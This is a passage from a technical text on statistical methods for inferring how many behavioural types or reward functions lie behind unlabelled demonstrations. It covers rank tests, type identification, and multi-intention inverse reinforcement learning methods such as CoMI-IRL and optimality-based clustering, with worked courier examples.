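Sampling error almost always gives an estimated matrix full rank, even when there is only one type. The analyst must therefore test whether the matrix is further from a lower rank than chance would explain. Kasahara and Shimotsu use Kleibergen and Paap's 2006 test, which is based on the matrix's singular values. The rank of a matrix is the number of its singular values that are not zero, so the test for rank $r$ checks whether all but the $r$ largest could be zero. In a large sample, the test statistic for an $s\times t$ matrix of rank $r$ has approximately a chi-squared distribution with $(s-r)(t-r)$ degrees of freedom.

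The analyst tests rank 1, then rank 2, and so on, and stops at the first rank that the test does not reject. Rejecting rank $r$ is evidence of at least $r+1$ types, but failing to reject it may mean only that the sample is too small.

Detecting small differences between types takes very large samples. For two equally common types who choose between two actions, the determinant is a quarter of the squared difference between their probabilities of choosing the first action. By the usual approximation, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level takes about 30 couriers when the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2, and about 77,000 when they are 0.6 and 0.5.

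Kasahara and Shimotsu ran simulations with three true types and samples of 500, 2,000 and 8,000. The procedures generally found the correct number of types more often in larger samples. Dividing continuous measurements into more categories did not always help, because it increased sampling error. Kasahara and Shimotsu suggest using one more category than the largest number of types the analyst wants to allow.

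One of their applications uses a British table that compares fathers' and sons' occupations. An earlier study had fitted models with two or three hidden classes to it. With five occupational categories, the test rejected four classes, which implies at least five, the most that a table of that size can show. With eight categories, the test gave seven classes at the 5% level and would have given six at the 1% level. Three information criteria, which penalise extra classes in different ways, gave five, six and eight.

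Another application, to a perception experiment, is closer to repeated choices in one state. In the experiment, 83 women each tried eight times to set a rod upright, and an attempt counted as a success if the error was within five degrees. The test found at least three types at the 10%, 5% and 1% significance levels, while other methods had given two, three or four. Each matrix in the test used only four of the eight attempts, so it could not have shown more than three types if each woman's chance of success was the same every time. The result therefore does not rule out a larger number.

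### When one type looks like two

The rank argument can overstate the number of types if a person's choices depend on each other for some reason other than their type. Suppose all couriers are alike, and 55% take the bridge on the first morning. On the second morning, couriers who took the bridge take it again with probability 0.773, and those who took the park switch to the bridge with probability 0.278. This habit produces the same table as the two types did.

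A third morning can distinguish between the explanations. If only the previous day's choice affects the next one, the first and third choices are independent among couriers of one type who took the bridge on the second morning. The determinant for this group is then zero under the habit explanation, but about 0.073 if there are two types without habits. More periods may be necessary to identify the types' choice probabilities as well. Kasahara and Shimotsu (2009) show that six periods are enough if behaviour depends only on the most recent period and the rule does not change over time.

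Learning has a similar effect when it depends on personal experience. A courier who crossed the bridge quickly on Monday may choose it again on Tuesday, while another who was equally inclined to use it but got stuck may not. If all couriers improve at the same rate regardless of what happens to them, the argument still works, because it allows a type's probabilities to change from one occasion to the next.

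Hidden conditions that last from one choice to the next can also make one type look like two. The rank argument assumes that unlogged influences on the choice are independent between occasions, given the type and the recorded state. Suppose every courier takes the bridge with probability 0.9 in dry weather and 0.2 in rain, half of all days are wet, and the log omits the weather. Two trips on the same day would again produce the table for two types. Using trips several weeks apart would largely avoid this.

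In the British data, a son who took over his father's shop would violate independence directly. Part of the high rank may therefore come from sons inheriting particular occupations rather than from many hidden classes. An analyst who ignores this dependence may report a lower bound that is too high.

### Recovering the types

Choices on two occasions can show that there are two types without showing how each type behaves. For example, the couriers' table would be the same if 60% of them took the bridge with probability 0.836 and 40% took it with probability 0.121. In *Identifying Behavioral Types*, Kops, Manzini and colleagues (2026) study what an analyst can learn about types from only the overall share of people who choose each option. They assume that the analyst has a list of types and knows which options each type might choose, but not how often.

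In a canteen that serves bean stew, omelette and steak, vegans choose only the stew, vegetarians choose the stew or the omelette, and meat eaters may choose anything. One can match each type with a different dish that it might choose: vegans with stew, vegetarians with omelette and meat eaters with steak. Kops and colleagues prove that if such a matching exists, then for almost all choice probabilities, any change in the types' shares changes the overall choices. If only one matching is possible, as in the canteen, this holds for all choice probabilities. If no matching exists, then whatever the choice probabilities are, some change in the shares leaves the overall choices the same.

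This result compares populations while holding each type's choice probabilities fixed. If those probabilities are unknown, it does not determine each type's share of the population. For example, if 20% of customers order steak, meat eaters could be 20% of customers and always order it, or 40% and order it half the time.

If demonstrators might take any action, a matching exists whenever there are at least as many actions as types. For example, if the analyst already knows that each type of courier takes the bridge with probability 0.9 or 0.2, an overall share of 55% implies that the two types are equally common. With three types and two routes, the overall share is not enough to determine how common each type is. Even when a matching exists, this can be impossible in exceptional cases, such as when two types have identical probabilities. Kops and colleagues show that excluding all exceptions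 requires that no two separate groups of types have the same combined set of possible options. Demonstrators who might take any action never meet this condition.

They also study types whose choices are fixed once a shared hidden state, such as the weather, is known. If all types choose differently in at least one state, each type's share of the population is identifiable except in special cases. Otherwise, changes in these shares can cancel out, as in an example adapted from theirs.

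| Type | Road on dry days | Road on wet days |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 1 |
| D | 3 | 2 |

If half of all days are wet, moving 1% of the population from type C to type D, and another 1% from type B to type A, doesn't change the overall use of any road. Road 1 gains users from road 2 on dry days and loses the same number to it on wet days.

Linking each person's choices on three occasions can identify both the shares and the choice probabilities. For each occasion $j$, let $v_j$ be a number such that any $v_j$ types can be matched with different options. With $r$ types, Kops and colleagues show that it is enough, except in special cases, to have

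$$v_1+v_2+v_3\ge2r+2.$$

For two types of courier and two routes, both sides equal 6, so a third morning is enough to recover the probabilities 0.9 and 0.2 and the equal shares, but not to label the groups.

Kops and colleagues suggest finding the number of types by starting with an upper bound and merging types that the analyst cannot tell apart. Unlike the rank, this method requires a list of possible types. *Estimation of the number of mixture components* (2019) gives an estimator of the number itself, to be used before estimating the rest of the mixture. It relies on an identifying assumption from earlier work by Hu, McAdams and Shum.

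### Policy types and reward types

The rank bounds the number of policies, and people with the same reward may follow different policies. Suppose the bridge's reward exceeds the park's by 2.20 in a one-step choice, and couriers choose each route with probability proportional to $\exp(r/\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the noise level. A courier takes the bridge with probability 0.9 if $\lambda=1$ and 0.75 if $\lambda=2$. A pool of both kinds of courier has a matrix of rank 2, but one reward explains all their choices.

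Beliefs can have the same effect. Suppose two couriers have the same dislike of traffic, $w=0.3$, but one thinks each attempt to cross the bridge succeeds with probability 0.8 and the other thinks the probability is 0.5. The first will prefer the bridge and the second the park. A difference in discount factors can also produce two policies from one reward, as with the patient and impatient couriers earlier.

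If all demonstrators use the same choice rule with the same noise level, discount factor and beliefs, each reward predicts only one policy, so the rank is a lower bound on the number of rewards. An unrestricted reward can fit any positive choice probabilities, so the smallest number of such rewards that reproduces the behaviour exactly is the number of policy types. The demonstrators may have more rewards than this if some of their rewards differ only by shaping terms.

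A common noise level is a strong assumption. The participants in Castillo and Freer's Dutch data, for example, differed widely in how consistently they chose. Suppose demonstrators make a one-step choice between two routes, and their noise levels may differ. Then all types who take the bridge more than half the time can share one reward, and all who take it less than half the time can share another. A high rank would then be compatible with two rewards, apart from any demonstrators who are exactly indifferent.

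With more actions, different noise levels can explain fewer of the differences between types. In a one-step choice, two types can share a reward only if one type's log-odds between every pair of actions are the same positive multiple of the other's. Checking this requires the types' choice probabilities, not just the rank. An analyst who recovers those probabilities from three or more occasions can test which policy types could share a reward. The analyst can then look for the fewest groups, as in the covering problem, but with policy types in place of individual demonstrations.

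## Using the bound before fitting a multi-intention model

Anyone who fits several reward functions to an unlabelled log must either choose how many to fit or use a method that infers the number. Most such methods estimate how many groups best describe the log, which can be more or fewer than $K_{\min}$, the number of rewards the log requires.

### Methods that fix or infer the number

The expectation-maximisation method that Babeş-Vroman and colleagues introduced in 2011 needs the number of rewards, $K$, in advance. It treats the log as a mixture in which reward $k$ accounts for a share $\rho_k$ of the trajectories. Given provisional rewards $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_K$, the probability that trajectory $\tau_i$ came from reward $k$ is

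$$u_{ik}=\frac{\rho_k\,p(\tau_i|\theta_k)}{\sum_j\rho_j\,p(\tau_i|\theta_j)}.$$

The algorithm refits each reward to the whole log with these probabilities as weights, updates the shares, and repeats. The probabilities for each trajectory sum to 1, even if no reward explains it well. For example, if two rewards are equally common and a trajectory has probability $10^{-6}$ under one and $10^{-9}$ under the other, the algorithm assigns it to the first with probability 0.999.

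The result also depends on the starting point. Snoswell and colleagues ran the algorithm on 100 randomly generated grid worlds with three intentions each, comparing random starts with starts from their method, LiMIIRL. LiMIIRL groups trajectories by their discounted feature totals and fits a reward to each group before expectation-maximisation begins. Both kinds of start fitted new trajectories about equally well, with average negative log-likelihoods of 20.05 for random starts and 19.65 for LiMIIRL. But the average clustering error, on a scale where 0 is perfect, was 0.13 for random starts and 0.03 for LiMIIRL.

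LiMIIRL still requires a value for $K$. Snoswell and colleagues suggest choosing it with an information criterion, cross-validation or a clustering method that infers the number of clusters. They used such a clustering method on taxi journeys in Porto and estimated about three clusters. The fitted rewards suggested that 85–90% of the drivers shared a preference for higher speed limits, while the rest differed in the areas and road types they preferred. However, the clustering used feature totals, and two drivers with the same reward can have very different totals if they are going to different places.

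Other methods infer the number while they fit the rewards. Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit Choi and Kim (2012) with doing this through a Dirichlet process, a prior that sets no limit on the number of groups. Their own version uses this kind of prior with neural-network rewards. Suppose that $M_k$ of the other $M-1$ trajectories currently belong to intention $k$. The prior probabilities that the remaining trajectory joins intention $k$ or starts a new one are

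$$\frac{M_k}{M-1+\alpha}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{\alpha}{M-1+\alpha},$$

where the analyst chooses $\alpha$. One of their two algorithms multiplies each by the probability of the trajectory's actions under the corresponding reward, then samples an assignment.

Suppose $\alpha=1$ and the other 60 trips in a log all belong to one intention. If a trip has probability 0.01 under that intention's reward and 0.5 under a new one, the weights are $60 \times 0.01 = 0.6$ and $1 \times 0.5 = 0.5$, so the trip starts a new intention with probability 0.45. With 600 other trips, that probability falls to 0.08. The new reward also starts from initial values that aren't fitted to the trip, so the trip may be improbable under it even if some other reward would explain it perfectly.

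The prior depends heavily on $\alpha$. With 200 trajectories, the expected number of intentions before seeing any behaviour is about 6 if $\alpha=1$ and 19 if $\alpha=5$. Rajasekaran, Zhang and Fu (2018), in *Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering*, combine a similar prior with expectation-maximisation and use resampling to discard unlikely clusters. They prove convergence only to a local optimum. They also point out that several clusters may be a sign that the reward is missing a feature that would better explain all the demonstrations.

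Inferring the number of groups can also fail badly. Mone and colleagues tested a nonparametric Bayesian method from 2015 on simulated robots. A version that solved the planning problem for each candidate reward would have taken about 50 hours per sampling round, so they used one without planning. This version found only one group in the Reacher task, where six trained policies had produced the demonstrations. In Walker2d it found 3.8 groups on average, close to the true three, but they hardly matched the true groups, with a normalised mutual information of 0.07 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match).

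### Grouping by behaviour first

Mone and colleagues' own method, CoMI-IRL, groups trajectories before it fits any rewards. A transformer maps each trajectory to a point in a space where similar behaviour should lie close together. During training, each trajectory passes through the transformer twice, with different units switched off at random. Training pulls the two points together and pushes them away from the points for other trajectories. It also pulls the points for short segments towards the point for their whole trajectory.

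The method then links each point to its nearest neighbours. If the network splits into separate pieces, each piece is a cluster. Otherwise, an algorithm searches for densely linked communities at many settings, and CoMI-IRL keeps the division that changes least when the settings change slightly. A standard single-reward method then fits a reward to each cluster, so CoMI-IRL determines the number of rewards from the data.

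Mone and colleagues compared CoMI-IRL with Ess-InfoGAIL, a 2023 method that learns clusters and rewards together. Ess-InfoGAIL needs $K$ and labels for a few demonstrations. They tested both methods on five simulated robots, with 100 demonstrations from each trained policy. The table gives the normalised mutual information between the clusters and the policies that produced the demonstrations, averaged over five runs.

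| Robot | Trained policies | Ess-InfoGAIL, $K=3$ | Ess-InfoGAIL, $K=6$ | Ess-InfoGAIL, $K=12$ | CoMI-IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 6 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| Pusher | 6 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Walker2d | 3 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.78 |
| Hopper | 3 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| HalfCheetah | 3 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 1.00 |

Ess-InfoGAIL did best on every robot when given the correct $K$. CoMI-IRL matched or beat it on all of them without needing $K$. Some of the tasks were easy, though, since ordinary K-means clustering of the raw trajectories also scored 1.00 on Pusher and Hopper when given the correct $K$.

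In Reacher, a robot arm moves its fingertip to one of six targets. CoMI-IRL found 12 clusters of behaviour because the elbow can bend either way for each target, but there are only six true rewards, since each depends only on the fingertip's distance from its target. If the reward class contains those six rewards and the demonstrations are close to optimal under them, six rewards are enough at a small tolerance.

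Splitting the targets also affected the fitted rewards. Mone and colleagues measured the distance between the fitted and true rewards on a scale where 0 is best. The average was 0.71 for CoMI-IRL's separate rewards and 0.62 for Ess-InfoGAIL with $K=6$. When they combined the two rewards for each target by taking the larger value, CoMI-IRL's distance fell to 0.54. They suggest that future work analyse how the clusters are related before fitting rewards, partly to detect excessive splitting. One way to do this would be to test whether two clusters could share a reward.

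CoMI-IRL also ended with too many clusters, four or five instead of three, when one of the three behaviours in Walker2d, Hopper and HalfCheetah was withheld at first and added later.

### Clustering by what people could have chosen

Similar behaviour does not reliably indicate similar rewards when people face different options. *Optimality-Based Clustering* (Shahmoradi and Lee, 2021) gives an example in which three people choose amounts of two goods, and each person has their own limit for each good.

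| Person | Limits | Recorded choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.5, 1) | (1.2, 1.2) |
| 2 | (1.5, 1) | (1.5, 0.6) |
| 3 | (2.5, 2.5) | (2.5, 0.3) |

K-means groups persons 1 and 2 because their choices are closest. But persons 2 and 3 both took as much as they could of good 1 and less than they could of good 2, so an objective that values only good 1 makes both choices optimal. Person 1's recorded amount of good 2 is slightly over the limit, which can happen with noisy data. An objective that values only good 2 fits that choice best.

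Shahmoradi and Lee's method finds the clusters and their objectives together. It comes from inverse optimisation, which infers an objective from observed decisions. Ties are a problem here too, because an objective that values only good 1 makes person 2's choice optimal, but no better than taking none of good 2. The method therefore minimises the largest distance between anyone's recorded choice and any choice that is optimal for them under their cluster's objective, so an objective scores badly if it also makes very different choices optimal.

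One test used 20 simulated people with different dietary requirements, divided into four clusters. The largest distance was 1.0 for the joint method, 4.3 for clustering the diets first and then inferring the objectives, and 10.3 for inferring each person's objective first and then clustering the objectives. In other tests, where everyone had the same constraints, clustering the choices first did nearly as well as the joint method. This suggests that clustering behaviour first is safer for demonstrators who share an environment and a starting point than for a log of journeys between many different places.

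Ahmadi, Dai and Ghobadi (2022), in *You Are What You Eat*, study people who share dietary limits, to recommend a diet for each group. Plain clustering reproduced people's unhealthy diets, while a single objective would give everyone the same recommendation. Their method recovers an objective for each cluster and represents the cluster by a diet that is optimal within the limits. It can also use the records of people who exceeded the limits, which an exact test would reject because no objective can make a forbidden choice optimal.

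Shahmoradi and Lee's method takes a number of clusters chosen by the user and gives lower and upper bounds on the largest distance. One can bound the number of objectives by running the method with one cluster, then two, and so on. A number of clusters is too small if the lower bound on the distance exceeds the tolerance, and large enough if the upper bound is within the tolerance. The tolerance applies to the distance between choices, which can be large even when the loss in return is small.

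### Testing before fitting

A similar check can be run before any multi-intention method. The procedure below combines feasibility tests for rewards, covering bounds and the random benchmarks that economists use. Researchers established these parts separately, so their results do not show how well the combined procedure works on a log of trajectories.

The analyst first fixes the unit within which the reward stays the same, the class of rewards, the discount factor and the treatment of ties. The class should match the model to be fitted. A lower bound for rewards that are linear in three features does not apply to neural-network rewards, because one neural-network reward might rationalise a set of demonstrations that no single linear reward could. For very flexible rewards, the bound will rarely exceed 2 unless the analyst rules out ties, so a more informative bound requires a narrower class,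 and the fitted model must also come from that class.

The next step is to test each demonstration alone. If no reward in the class rationalises a demonstration, adding rewards cannot help. An alternative policy that beats it under every reward may show what went wrong, such as a missing feature, an error in the transition model or a unit that is too large. If no such fault turns up, the next step is to find the smallest tolerance at which the demonstration passes. Suppose 199 of 200 demonstrations pass at 0.05 and the last one passes only at 0.3. Setting that one aside and reporting it is better than raising the tolerance for all 200.

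The next step is then to look for conflict sets, first among pairs and then among larger groups. Their members can show why the count is high. If one demonstration belongs to every conflict set, the case for a second reward depends on that one record, which may be wrong. If morning trips conflict only with evening trips, the log may omit traffic conditions. In that case, adding traffic to the state may be better than adding a reward.

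The next step is to compute lower and upper bounds on $K_{\min}$ over a range of tolerances, both for the observed demonstrations and for simulated random demonstrators in the same environments. If the log links several choices to each person, the rank of the joint frequencies of those choices gives a separate lower bound on the number of policy types.

The last step is to fit models with several values of $K$, from the lower bound to somewhat past the upper bound. The consistent groups that gave the upper bound can serve as starting clusters for expectation-maximisation, as the feature clusters do in LiMIIRL. After fitting, one can compute each demonstration's shortfall under the fitted reward that suits it best. If every shortfall is within the tolerance, those rewards cover the log, and their number is an upper bound on $K_{\min}$. If some shortfalls exceed the tolerance, the fit may have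 stopped at a poor local optimum even though $K$ is large enough.

### What the bounds allow an analyst to conclude

In the earlier pool of 200 demonstrations, no reward could rationalise more than 60, so at least four rewards were necessary. If the limit of 60 holds at a tolerance of 0.05, a model with three rewards can explain at most 180 demonstrations within that tolerance. The analyst may still prefer three rewards and treat the remaining 20 or more demonstrations as mistakes, but should then say so and check whether a mistake rate of at least 10% is plausible.

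A model with more rewards than the upper bound may still be correct. Suppose one courier has $w=0.02$, another has $w=0.4$, and both take the bridge before the roadworks. A single reward with $w=0.2$ is enough to explain both trips. During the roadworks, the first courier would still take the bridge and the second would switch to the park, but the single reward predicts that both would switch. The original log cannot show that a second reward is necessary, but trips made during the roadworks could.

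If the lower bound is 3 and the upper bound is 9, the tests have shown that one or two rewards are too few and that nine are enough, but they give no reason to prefer one number between the bounds over another. A small upper bound also means little if random demonstrators need just as few rewards.

Even when the bounds meet, the grouping may not be unique, as with the five cyclists. An analyst who fits rewards to only one grouping may mistake an arbitrary choice for a fact about the demonstrators. It is better to fit rewards to several groupings and see which conclusions hold in all of them.

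### When a prior or an information criterion disagrees

A bound on the number of rewards requires only a limit on the size of people's mistakes. Existing methods for choosing that number, such as the Bayesian information criterion and a Dirichlet-process prior, need a model of how probable each trajectory is under each reward, including how often people make mistakes of different sizes. Under the Bayesian information criterion, an extra reward is justified only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than $\tfrac12\ln n$ for each added parameter, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations. However, the probabilistic methods can use frequencies, which the bound does not use.

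Suppose 200 couriers each make one trip under the same conditions, and half take each of two routes. One reward that makes the routes equally good gives every trip a probability of 0.5. Two equally common rewards, one almost always leading to the first route and the other to the second, also give every trip a probability of 0.5. The second reward doesn't improve the likelihood, so the model with one reward scores better on the criterion. But if the analyst rules out rewards that make the routes equally good, $K_{\min}$ is 2.

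Suppose instead that each courier makes ten trips and always takes the same route. A courier's record then has probability $0.5^{10}$ with the tied reward and 0.5 with the two rewards. The log-likelihood rises by about 1,248, while the penalty for the two extra parameters is about 5.3, so the criterion now chooses two rewards. It needed repeated choices to distinguish couriers with different aims from indifferent couriers. $K_{\min}$ is still 2, because the bound assumes that no courier is indifferent.

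The probabilistic methods can also choose more rewards than are needed to explain the log. If some couriers are more careless than others, a mixture model with a single noise level may need two rewards to match how often each group makes each choice, although one reward explains both groups within a modest tolerance. Local optima can distort the number chosen, because the criterion compares the likelihoods that the fitting algorithm reached. For example, three rewards can look better than four if the run with four stops at a poor solution.

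When a criterion or a prior leads to fewer rewards than the lower bound, the analyst can examine the demonstrations that fall outside the tolerance. If they come from a few people who behave the same way every time, another reward is plausible. If they are isolated trips by people who otherwise fit the model, mistakes are a more likely explanation. When the chosen number exceeds the upper bound, the analyst can check whether the extra rewards favour different outcomes or differ only in how consistently people follow them. The analyst can also check whether the extra rewards improve predictions in environments missing from the original log.
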